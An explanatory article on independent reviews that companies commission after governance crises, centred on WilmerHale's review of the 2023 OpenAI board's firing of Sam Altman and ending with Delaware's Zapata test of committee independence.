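# Independent reviews commissioned by AI companies after governance crises

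## What a commissioned review is and what it can be for

A commissioned review is an examination of a company's conduct by outsiders the company chose and hired. The sponsor is the company, board or committee that orders the review and sets its terms. The reviewers are the outsiders, usually lawyers and sometimes researchers or consultants. Companies tend to commission these reviews after something has gone wrong in public, such as the sudden dismissal of a chief executive or an accusation that managers broke the company's own safety rules, and they usually call them "independent reviews" or "independent investigations". The best-known case among AI companies is the law firm WilmerHale's review of the OpenAI board's decision to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

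Charities and public bodies also commission reviews of this kind. In August 2019 the board of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, hired the law firm Taylor Wessing to investigate complaints of misconduct at its Berlin secretariat, as the board's ethics committee had recommended. The firm also investigated allegations that *The Guardian* had published about the working environment. Taylor Wessing reported to the board that November, and the board then set up a separate panel for complaints the firm had not heard or not dealt with. The organisation under examination therefore chose the investigators, received their report and decided what was still missing from it.

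### How it differs from other kinds of scrutiny

Four other procedures can cover the same events, and it is easy to mix them up, since people call nearly all of them independent.

| Procedure | Who orders it | Who can compel evidence | Who owns the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned review | The company, its board or a committee | Nobody, though the company can tell its own staff to cooperate | The sponsor |
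| Regulator's investigation | The regulator | The regulator, within its legal powers | The regulator |
| Court case | A claimant or prosecutor | The court | The court, whose judgment binds the parties |
| Statutory public inquiry | A government minister | The chair of the inquiry | The minister or chair, with a duty to publish |
| Routine audit | The company, usually because law or contract requires it | Nobody directly, though the law often obliges the company to answer the auditor | The auditor signs an opinion for the readers of the accounts |

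The power to compel cooperation matters most when somebody refuses to help. Hired reviewers can ask for messages and interviews, but a former director or an investor can decline, and a sponsor that withholds a document usually breaks no law. A regulator can investigate without being invited. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ran its own inquiry into Save the Children UK. It published the results in the *Save the Children UK Inquiry report*, including its view that the charity had made serious errors in responding to allegations.

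A statutory public inquiry resembles a commissioned review. Under the United Kingdom's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister orders the inquiry, appoints the whole panel, sets the terms of reference, and may later amend them or end the inquiry early. The inquiry often examines the government's own conduct. Unlike a commissioned review, however, it must follow rules set by statute. The minister must not appoint anyone whose interest in the matter, or closeness to an interested party, could reasonably cast doubt on the panel's impartiality. The chair can take evidence on oath and can demand any witnesses and documents that a civil court could demand. The report must be published in full, except for material that the law or the public interest gives reason to withhold, which can include commercial secrets. The panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. No minister has ever used the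 power to remove a chair or end an inquiry early, according to *Public inquiries*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

Inquiries seldom need to use their power to compel evidence. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a panel will usually ask informally first, and people comply with the vast majority of such requests. Hired reviewers also rely on requests, but a witness at an inquiry has an extra reason to comply, knowing that a summons can follow.

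Governments also hold inquiries without statutory powers, and can convert them into statutory ones. The UK government did this with the inquiry into Horizon, the faulty accounting software whose figures the Post Office had used to prosecute its own branch managers. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) describes how the Post Office affair, the infected blood scandal and the violence at Orgreave during the 1984 miners' strike all went through several investigations that failed to uncover the underlying problems before campaigners won a public inquiry. These examples don't show how often weaker investigations fail, because campaigners would not have needed a public inquiry if an earlier investigation had succeeded.

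A routine audit happens on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. The London School of Economics describes the historical role of audits as the neutral gathering, evaluation and presentation of evidence about an organisation's performance and status. The AI industry is still working out its own version. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a shared standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Control of the results is already in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An evaluator who accepted such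 terms would be in the same position as a commissioned reviewer when it comes to publishing findings.

### Ordinary reasons to order one

Companies often have practical reasons to commission a review, although it is natural to suspect that they are paying to be cleared. The board may not know what happened, because directors mostly see what managers show them, and managers' accounts conflict after a crisis. Directors also commonly have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide, and an outside investigation is one way to show that they met it.

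A review can also help a company that expects a lawsuit or a regulator's questions and needs to establish the facts first. If lawyers gather those facts, privilege (the legal right to keep communications between lawyer and client secret) may keep them out of an opponent's hands. *Early warning signs*, an article by the law firm DWF, makes a related point about a British bill that would require public authorities and some private bodies to be candid with inquiries. It argues that an organisation can't give an accurate account of events it doesn't yet understand, and may need an independent investigation first. DWF has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

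Some sponsors also want advice. In July 2022 an outside investigator told Canadian parliamentarians about a "twin mandate" to investigate alleged breaches of a code of conduct and to report any policy or systemic problems found along the way, to help the organisation move forward (openparliament.ca, 2022). A sponsor who wanted only an acquittal would have little reason to ask for advice.

Finally, a review can calm staff even before the reviewers have found anything. The promise that an outsider will look into the matter gives people a reason to wait before they resign or go to the press.

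### What a company loses in a crisis

When the company calms its staff, it is trying to repair its legitimacy, which is the belief among relevant audiences that an organisation's power or conduct is proper. In the standard account, *Managing Legitimacy*, the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) defined legitimacy as a general impression that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs that a society has built up. People may hold this impression without ever examining it. Suchman later advised dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, describes legitimacy simply as perceived appropriateness.

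Legitimacy is a perception, so a company can keep or lose it regardless of how well it behaves. Legitimation is the process of gaining or restoring legitimacy, whether or not the organisation deserves it.

Suchman distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and four days later he was back, after an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls. Investors had money at stake and employees had their jobs, and a charge of lacking candour gave neither group much reason to set those interests aside. (Some employees may also have thought the dismissal unjust, so the example isn't pure.)

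An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing. Anthropic appeals to that judgment through its structure. When the company went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but an independent trust that exists to protect the company's mission can appoint a majority of the directors. OpenAI makes a similar appeal through the nonprofit foundation that controls it, but critics reject that appeal. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the profit-making company.

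An organization has cognitive legitimacy when it does not occur to people to question whether it is legitimate. Deephouse and colleagues illustrate this with a saying from the 1960s, "no one ever lost their job by buying IBM". IBM was the accepted standard, so buyers only had to defend choosing something else. An office that subscribes to ChatGPT because it is the chatbot everyone has heard of treats OpenAI in much the same way.

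Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four states: accepted, when nobody is examining them; proper, when somebody has examined them and approved; debated; and illegitimate. In these terms, a scandal moves a company from accepted to debated by making people question it, and a favourable review can then move it to proper. Proper is less secure than accepted, because an organisation that people have had to examine is easier to doubt than one they never thought about.

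According to *Reintegrating the Corrupt Organization* (2008), an article in the *Academy of Management Review*, an organisation that loses legitimacy through a transgression will probably lose support and access to resources and be more likely to fail, and it has to rebuild its legitimacy among several groups at once. These groups may want different things from a review. For example, investors may want the matter closed, while employees may want to know who lied.

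### Checking as a source of comfort

A review can reassure people even if the reviewers learn nothing. Michael Power argued this about auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. From the early 1980s, auditing spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching, the environment and many other fields. Power attributed the spread to political demands for accountability.

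The argument is roughly that outsiders cannot see into an organisation, so they settle for knowing that somebody has checked it. The organisation responds by building records and controls that are easy to check. The auditor checks those and issues a certificate, which reassures outsiders but may reveal little about the underlying work, even if nobody lies. Critics questioned how such effects persist and change. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) points to an answer that took over 20 years to arrive. It is a model of how the audit trail, the habit of keeping records so that someone can check them, shapes organisations from within.

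The argument applies only partly to commissioned reviews. An audit follows a template year after year, whereas a review usually centres on one accusation, so reviewers can rely less on routine. But readers of a short public summary of a review, much like readers of an audit certificate, learn only which firm did the work and what it concluded, and have to take the rest on trust. Official scrutiny can also become a ritual. Deephouse and colleagues allow that regulators may give some prominent organisations only pro forma attention.

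### When a review is a test

A commissioned review can test a decision or restore legitimacy, and a good one often does both. If reviewers who could have found that a chief executive lied look hard and find that he told the truth, employees and investors have a sound reason to trust him again, because the review tested his honesty.

Criticism can restore confidence too. Deephouse and colleagues cite experimental work by Elsbach from 1994, in which accounts that acknowledged failings worked better than those that denied responsibility. They also cite a 2012 study by Lamin and Zaheer of companies accused of using sweatshop labour, where highly defensive responses slowed the recovery of legitimacy with the general public. Both studies concern companies' own statements, so they bear on reviews only indirectly. Still, they suggest that an unwelcome finding may harm a sponsor less than the sponsor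 expects.

The difficulty is that restored confidence looks the same from outside whether or not anyone tested anything. Three conditions separate the cases. A review tests a decision if an adverse finding

- was possible,
- would reach people outside the circle under review, and
- could change what the company does.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells a medical chatbot. Its rules require the head of safety to sign off every new version. The chief executive releases one without the signature, and the head of safety resigns and tells a newspaper. The board hires a law firm to find out whether the chief executive broke the rule. The lawyers can read every message about the release and interview any employee. They report to three directors who had no part in the release and who can dismiss the chief executive or withdraw the new version. Two months later the lawyers conclude that the rule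 had an exception for emergencies, and that this was one. The chief executive has earned the clearance because the review tested the decision.

With everything else the same, the board could have asked whether the chief executive committed a crime, but nobody had alleged one and the answer was never in doubt. Or it could have kept the original question but had the lawyers report only to the chief executive, who could then withhold an unwelcome report. Or it could have left both the question and the recipient unchanged but promised, before the lawyers started, to keep the chief executive and the new version whatever they found. The lawyers might then discover the truth and the three directors might read it, but nothing would change as a result. In each case, Larkfield would pay the same firm for the same two months and could issue nearly the same press release at the end.

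In practice, a review can meet a condition partly. An adverse finding may be possible but unlikely, for example, because the reviewers never saw the key messages. A review can also reach people outside the circle without being published. A confidential report to directors with no stake in the matter can be a real test, though the public then has little way of knowing that it was. The conditions don't depend on the sponsor's motive. A sponsor who sincerely wants the facts for a lawsuit may keep them within the circle, and one who wanted good headlines may hire reviewers who uncover damaging facts.

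Whether findings change anything depends partly on whether the sponsor has prepared for them. Guildhall Chambers' *Independent workplace investigation* (2025), advice from barristers who do this work, recommends that the sponsor plan its response during the investigation, so that it can review the report and act on it as soon as it arrives.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Sir Alex Allan's independent review* describes a real review that appears to meet all three conditions. The ombudsman, which handles complaints about British government departments and the health service in England, asked Allan to examine its procedures before and during its employment of a former managing director. Allan found mistakes in how it had handled correspondence about the man's role in events at a previous employer. The ombudsman's board made the mistakes public, accepted the findings in full,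 changed how the organisation deals with such correspondence and began tightening its pre-employment checks. But these were procedural mistakes, which a board can admit more easily than dishonesty by senior leaders.

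## OpenAI's review of the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can) benefits humanity. It later added a for-profit company to raise money, which the nonprofit's board still controlled in 2023. A nonprofit has no owners, so the directors' duty was to the mission. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote.

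### The firing and the return

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Toner testified in 2026 that one starting point for the firing was Sutskever confiding his worries about Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had also collected messages from the company's Slack. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that they ran to seventy pages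 and that Sutskever sent them in a self-deleting form because he was afraid of Altman.

On Friday 17 November, at a virtual meeting, the other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, but they gave no examples. Brockman quit the company the same day.

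The directors then said almost nothing. Ronan Farrow investigated the episode for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz. In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he said that the directors had received what some of them now acknowledge was bad legal advice, and that they essentially stopped taking calls. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not find anyone to explain what had happened. People guessed that Altman had been fired for embezzlement or sex crimes, since those were the usual reasons for such a sudden dismissal.

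Hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding that Altman and Brockman come back. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had put in Altman's place, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and did not get one that satisfied her. Investors also lobbied hard for Altman's return. Some of them have since told Farrow that they would have been more worried about Altman if they had known the directors' full allegations.

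On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined as a member. Altman did not regain his board seat.

### The promise of an investigation

The departing directors wanted Altman's conduct examined and, according to Farrow, made an investigation a condition of leaving. They had no part in running the review. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, ran it instead.

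Farrow describes Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman "helped install". At the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his terms for returning. California Insider reports that these included getting rid of the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman's connection to the two directors gave critics a reason to doubt the committee's independence before the lawyers began their work. It doesn't prove that Taylor and Summers went easy on him. Both had reputations to protect, and neither had taken part in the firing.

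The order of events was also awkward, because the new board reinstated Altman before investigating. It could still have dismissed him after an adverse finding, but that would have meant firing him a second time after his staff had revolted over the first. Everyone involved knew that this would be very disruptive.

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and on 8 December announced that they had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor promised "an effective and timely review", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Sahni was a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan who was about to become WilmerHale's managing partner.

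OpenAI announced that it had hired WilmerHale at a time when the law firm's own reputation needed repair. Three days earlier, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, whom the firm's lawyers had coached, gave narrow, legalistic answers at a congressional hearing on antisemitism. The Pennsylvania president resigned days after the hearing.

Before the review's outcome was known, Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that it "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees upset by the firing. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, was more hopeful. He thought WilmerHale could clarify why the firing happened and so help the new board make credible decisions, but he warned that secrecy would make OpenAI look as if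 it had something to hide. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that publicising an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. Bloomberg Law said it was unclear whether WilmerHale would write a report.

Gaugush was describing the purpose of the review before there were any findings. De Bretteville's remark was the better guide to what OpenAI later did.

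### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024, exactly three months after hiring the firm. In the announcement, the board's special committee released a summary of the findings. The summary is in OpenAI's words rather than the reviewers', and it remains the only account of the findings that OpenAI has published.

According to the summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews, including with members of the old board, their advisers and OpenAI executives. Many employees and current and former directors cooperated, but some may not have, and OpenAI did not name anyone in either group. If each chat message or short thread counted as a document, 30,000 is a less impressive total, since OpenAI did so much of its business on Slack. "Dozens" could mean 30 people or 90. Thirty interviews would cover the directors, senior executives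 and advisers, but few of the lower-level employees who had dealt with Altman.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman led to his firing. In the material OpenAI released, WilmerHale did not say what had broken the trust or who was to blame.

WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and its reasons. This favours the directors who fired Altman, because it means they were not using the phrase "not consistently candid" to hide another motive. It does not mean the accusation was correct, since the directors could have sincerely lost trust in Altman and still been mistaken about him.

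The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The summary then lists concerns that did not lead to the decision: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. This passage was probably the most valuable to investors and customers, since it ruled out the alarming explanations, such as a dangerous model or a fraud. The list does not mention what Altman had told the board, which was what the board had complained about.

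WilmerHale faulted the old directors' procedure, finding that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to important stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Thezvi quotes a *New Yorker* passage about a tense call after the firing, on which the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him replying, "I can't change my personality."

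The last finding is that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

After considering WilmerHale's findings, the committee recommended that the full board endorse the rehiring of Altman and Brockman, and the board declared its full confidence in both. Taylor said that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders. The summary does not attribute that opinion to WilmerHale. The firm had assessed the firing, and the committee used that assessment to judge who should run the company.

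Only one clause in the summary's findings, the one about removal, judges Altman's behaviour. Nearly all the rest concerns the people who fired him: what they believed, what they failed to foresee, how they carried out the firing and whether they had the power to do it. This emphasis is natural in a review of a decision, but it left readers knowing very little about whether Altman had been candid.

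### Between "discretion" and "mandate"

A board acts within its discretion when it has the power to do what it did and stays within the limits of that power, even if it uses the power badly. Conduct mandates removal when it is so serious that the directors have no acceptable alternative. Few executives ever do anything that serious, and boards dismiss many who haven't. A board may either fire or keep a chief executive for a wide range of less serious conduct.

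WilmerHale's last finding, that the board had the discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct did not mandate it, doesn't settle whether he lied or whether firing him was wise. The finding would be true if Altman had repeatedly misled the directors about matters too small to require his removal, since they could either fire him or keep him and watch him more closely. It would also be true if he had always told the truth and the directors had misread him. Nothing would then mandate firing him, but they still could, because a chief executive who serves at the board's pleasure has no right to the job.

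The lawyers' conclusion that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal would imply that they found no lies to the board only if they thought any such lie required removal. OpenAI has not published the standard they used. Boards sometimes keep an executive who has misled them, usually because losing the person would do more harm.

The summary's wording was easy to misread. On the day of the announcement, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described the summary as absolving the board for firing Altman while also finding that it should not have fired him. In the published text, WilmerHale found that the board did not have to fire him, not that it should not have. The article was otherwise careful, and it pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

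A nonprofit board might have wanted to know whether dismissal was appropriate. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, addressed this question at the 2026 trial, saying that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and his answer rested on assumed facts. Still, his standard is a recognisable one for a charity with a safety mission, and the WilmerHale summary has no corresponding finding.

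### What OpenAI changed

Alongside the findings, OpenAI announced several changes to how it governed itself:

- a new set of corporate governance guidelines
- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy

Of these measures, the hotline best addresses what happened in 2023, when complaints about Altman reached the directors through private conversations and self-deleting messages. A channel that protected the sender might have brought in the complaints earlier and in a more organized form. OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale had recommended any of these measures or whether the board had planned them anyway.

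The board also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried that the old directors' replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

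And Altman rejoined the board. He therefore came out of the review with more formal power than he had when it started.

### How wide the review was

The committee had hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman, which suggests a period of a few weeks in the autumn of 2023. But according to the summary, the lawyers also evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, and others they identified themselves. On a generous reading, this scope includes everything in Sutskever's memo and more.

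Drawing on the *New Yorker* article, Thezvi writes that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop a promised investigation of his earlier conduct. He says the review covered only narrow claims about possible crimes, and that those conducting it looked for a way to "acquit" Altman. Thezvi was not neutral, since he considered it very obvious that Altman cannot be trusted, and he was condensing a section of a very long article into a few lines.

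WilmerHale's review seems to have looked for more than crimes, since it ruled on whether the directors gave their real reasons and whether they heard Altman out, neither of which is a criminal matter. But both rulings are about the directors. The published summary's only finding about Altman is that his removal wasn't mandatory, which is what one would expect from lawyers who had looked for grave misconduct and found none.

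OpenAI maintains that the review covered many issues, while critics believe that it avoided the main one. Both may be partly right, because lawyers can "evaluate" a long list of complaints and ask of each only whether it was bad enough to require a dismissal. If an executive said that Altman had told her one thing and a colleague the opposite, such a reviewer could read the messages, agree that it had happened, and decide that it did not require his dismissal. The complaint would have been within the scope of the review but would not be reflected in the result.

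The review does not seem to have covered OpenAI's corporate structure, in which a nonprofit board tried to govern a business worth tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law asked in December 2023 whether WilmerHale would scrutinise that structure. The summary of the review contains no finding about it, although the events of November 2023 were in large part a test of whether the structure worked.

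### No written report

In April 2026, two years after the review, Farrow and Marantz reported that no full report existed. They had worked on their article for 18 months and spoken to more than a hundred people. WilmerHale had delivered its findings in oral briefings, and the only public account, according to Farrow, was a press release of about 800 words. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed.

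Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI was private and growing fast. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies brought down by accounting fraud and already under federal investigation, and their boards had much less freedom to stay quiet. Still, the earlier investigations show that WilmerHale was used to putting its findings in writing when a client wanted it to.

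Accounts differ on who heard the briefings. Altman told the writers he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow had asked whether anyone besides the two directors overseeing the review had ever heard the lawyers' findings. He has said that Altman's statement appears to be untrue, but that Altman may have been misinformed.

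The source is anonymous, which is a reason for caution, but OpenAI's 2024 summary is more consistent with that person's account than with Altman's. It says WilmerHale briefed the special committee "several times", and the committee then made a recommendation to the full board. OpenAI mentions no briefing for anyone else. It could have arranged one later for the three directors elected that day, and if so, a dated invitation or a line in the minutes would confirm it.

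The dispute matters because those directors supervise Altman. If they never heard the findings, they knew about as much of the evidence as the public did when they began supervising a chief executive whom an earlier board had accused of dishonesty. Farrow says some directors think the briefing should have happened, and thezvi quotes one from the *New Yorker* article who thought doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

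Without a written report, a board also depends on the memories of the people involved in the review. Summers resigned in November 2025, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). His resignation was unrelated to the review, but the board lost one of the two people who had overseen it.

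Lawyers have defended the review as independent and comprehensive, and one director saw no need for a written report. Their case is better than critics usually admit. Oral reporting is a common precaution when a company expects lawsuits, and OpenAI was right to expect them, since Musk sued the same year WilmerHale finished. A board also doesn't need a document to make a decision. If the lawyers told Taylor and Summers everything, and the two could ask whatever they liked, they may have learned more than they would have from a cautious written report.

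The findings themselves also give some reason to trust the review. Lawyers who had set out to please Altman would have had little reason to confirm that the old board had given its true reasons for firing him, or that it had acted within its powers. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier, was on the board that declared its confidence in him in March 2024. If D'Angelo knew the findings in full, his change of position is some evidence that they were not damning.

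Later journalism also supports one part of the result. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found no single smoking gun, only an accumulation of smaller episodes. Farrow also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life, which rivals had been spreading, and could not corroborate them. Reporters who were trying hard to find a disqualifying act did not find one, so it is quite plausible that lawyers with access to the company's files didn't either.

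The objection about the briefings remains unanswered. An oral report can inform directors as well as a written one, but only if they hear it.

### The old directors' account

Toner and McCauley continued to criticize Altman after the review. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders at OpenAI had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. In a podcast interview that month, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

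Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They rejected the accusations and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in their own frequent dealings with him. They also cited the WilmerHale review, which they said had found that no AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing him.

That claim goes beyond the summary, which describes the old directors' motives. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not driven their decision. The lawyers may also have considered whether safety concerns would have justified or required the decision, but the text that OpenAI released contains no finding on this. The reply also did not address Toner's central complaint, her accusation that Altman had misled the board. The summary lists things that did not cause the firing, and misleading the board is not among them.

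Two years later, Toner testified in a recorded deposition that there was "no one single cause" for the firing and that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", that a series of crises had stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them. She also said that others at the company were copying him. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that the phrase "toxic culture of lying", from the 2024 article, was repeated to the jury.

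Murati was more specific, testifying that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without informing it, which supports part of Toner's 2024 account.

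Altman said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive.

Several of these witnesses had interests in the outcome. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But Murati's testimony does not seem vindictive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said Altman had at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart.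 Her view that his deception did not require his removal matches WilmerHale's last finding.

Most of the testimony is compatible with the summary. Toner's "pattern" and McCauley's doubts describe a breakdown in trust from the directors' side, and Altman's "misunderstandings" may describe the same breakdown from his. Other accounts support WilmerHale's criticism of the procedure. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought Toner and McCauley came across as amateurs, partly because nobody had investigated before the firing. Farrow reports a similar opinion from a former OpenAI director, who called the old board "very JV", meaning like a school's second-string team.

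WilmerHale's finding that the decision to fire Altman did not arise out of concerns about product safety conflicts with other accounts. Sutskever had concluded in his memo that Altman's behaviour did not create an environment suited to building a safe artificial general intelligence, and McCauley testified that she was worried about oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise. The *New Yorker* article also reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman did not mention this in hours of briefing the directors, and McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting.

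The two accounts can both be true if the directors were afraid of relying on a chief executive whose word they doubted, and who was often their only source of information about safety at the company, rather than of any particular product. In that sense the finding is accurate. But the summary suggests that safety had nothing to do with the firing, which is hard to believe given the testimony.

An advisory jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board in 2023.

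## Who commissions the review and how independence is tested

The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not have to decide whether OpenAI's special committee was independent, and no other court has ruled on it. The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have the most developed test of whether directors can fairly investigate their own colleagues. They often apply it when a special committee asks them to dismiss a shareholder's lawsuit.

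### From the board to the law firm

A board that wants an outside review usually forms a special committee of a few directors who had no part in the matter and gives it authority to investigate. The committee hires a law firm, which takes instructions only from the committee and reports to it. The company pays, but the executives under review should have no say in the work.

Some committees can act on their findings without the board's approval. In 2002, Oracle gave a committee full authority over several lawsuits. OpenAI's committee instead made a recommendation to the full board. At other companies, an executive hires the reviewing firm directly, so the reviewers answer to management even if managers are under suspicion.

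Conflicts of interest can arise at every stage of a review, from choosing the directors who oversee it to hiring the law firm that conducts it. Directors who sat on the board during the events may be implicated, so companies often recruit new ones to investigate, but the old directors choose them. The law firm may have advised on the conduct it is examining, or it may hope for future work from the company.

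Past work is fairly easy to check. Oracle's committee looked at what its lawyers, Simpson Thacher, had billed another company where one of the accused directors sat on the board. It found one bill of under $50,000 and an older one of $62,355, and decided that the sums didn't matter. Billing records can't show whether a firm hopes for future work. Personal ties are even harder to check, since people disagree about which friendships and loyalties would sway a decent person.

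### The rule in Zapata

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Directors normally control the company's lawsuits, but they have an interest in dropping one in which they are the defendants. The Delaware Supreme Court decided in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) when a board committee may have such a suit dismissed.

In 1975 William Maldonado sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. He alleged that they had brought forward the date for exercising stock options, which cut their taxes and cost the company a tax deduction of about the same size. By June 1979 four of the defendants had left the board. The remaining directors appointed two new ones, made them an "Independent Investigation Committee", and declared that the committee's decision would be final. That September the committee concluded that the litigation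 should end. *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, reports that the committee gave twelve reasons, including weak claims, legal costs, bad publicity and harm to staff morale.

A federal judge in New York accepted this as an ordinary business decision, which courts rarely question. A Delaware judge held that the committee had no power to stop the shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both positions. It allowed committees to seek dismissal but refused to defer to them, because directors who judge fellow directors may be biased without knowing it. A judge now proceeds in two steps:

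1. The company must show that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and made a reasonable investigation, and that it had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. If a real factual dispute remains about any of this, the lawsuit continues.
2. If the company succeeds, the judge may still apply the court's own business judgment and ask whether ending the suit is best for the company.

Courts usually presume that directors acted properly and leave the challenger to prove otherwise. Under *Zapata*, the company has to prove that the directors on its committee acted properly, and any unresolved doubt counts against the committee. The judge does not have to decide whether the accused directors did anything wrong.

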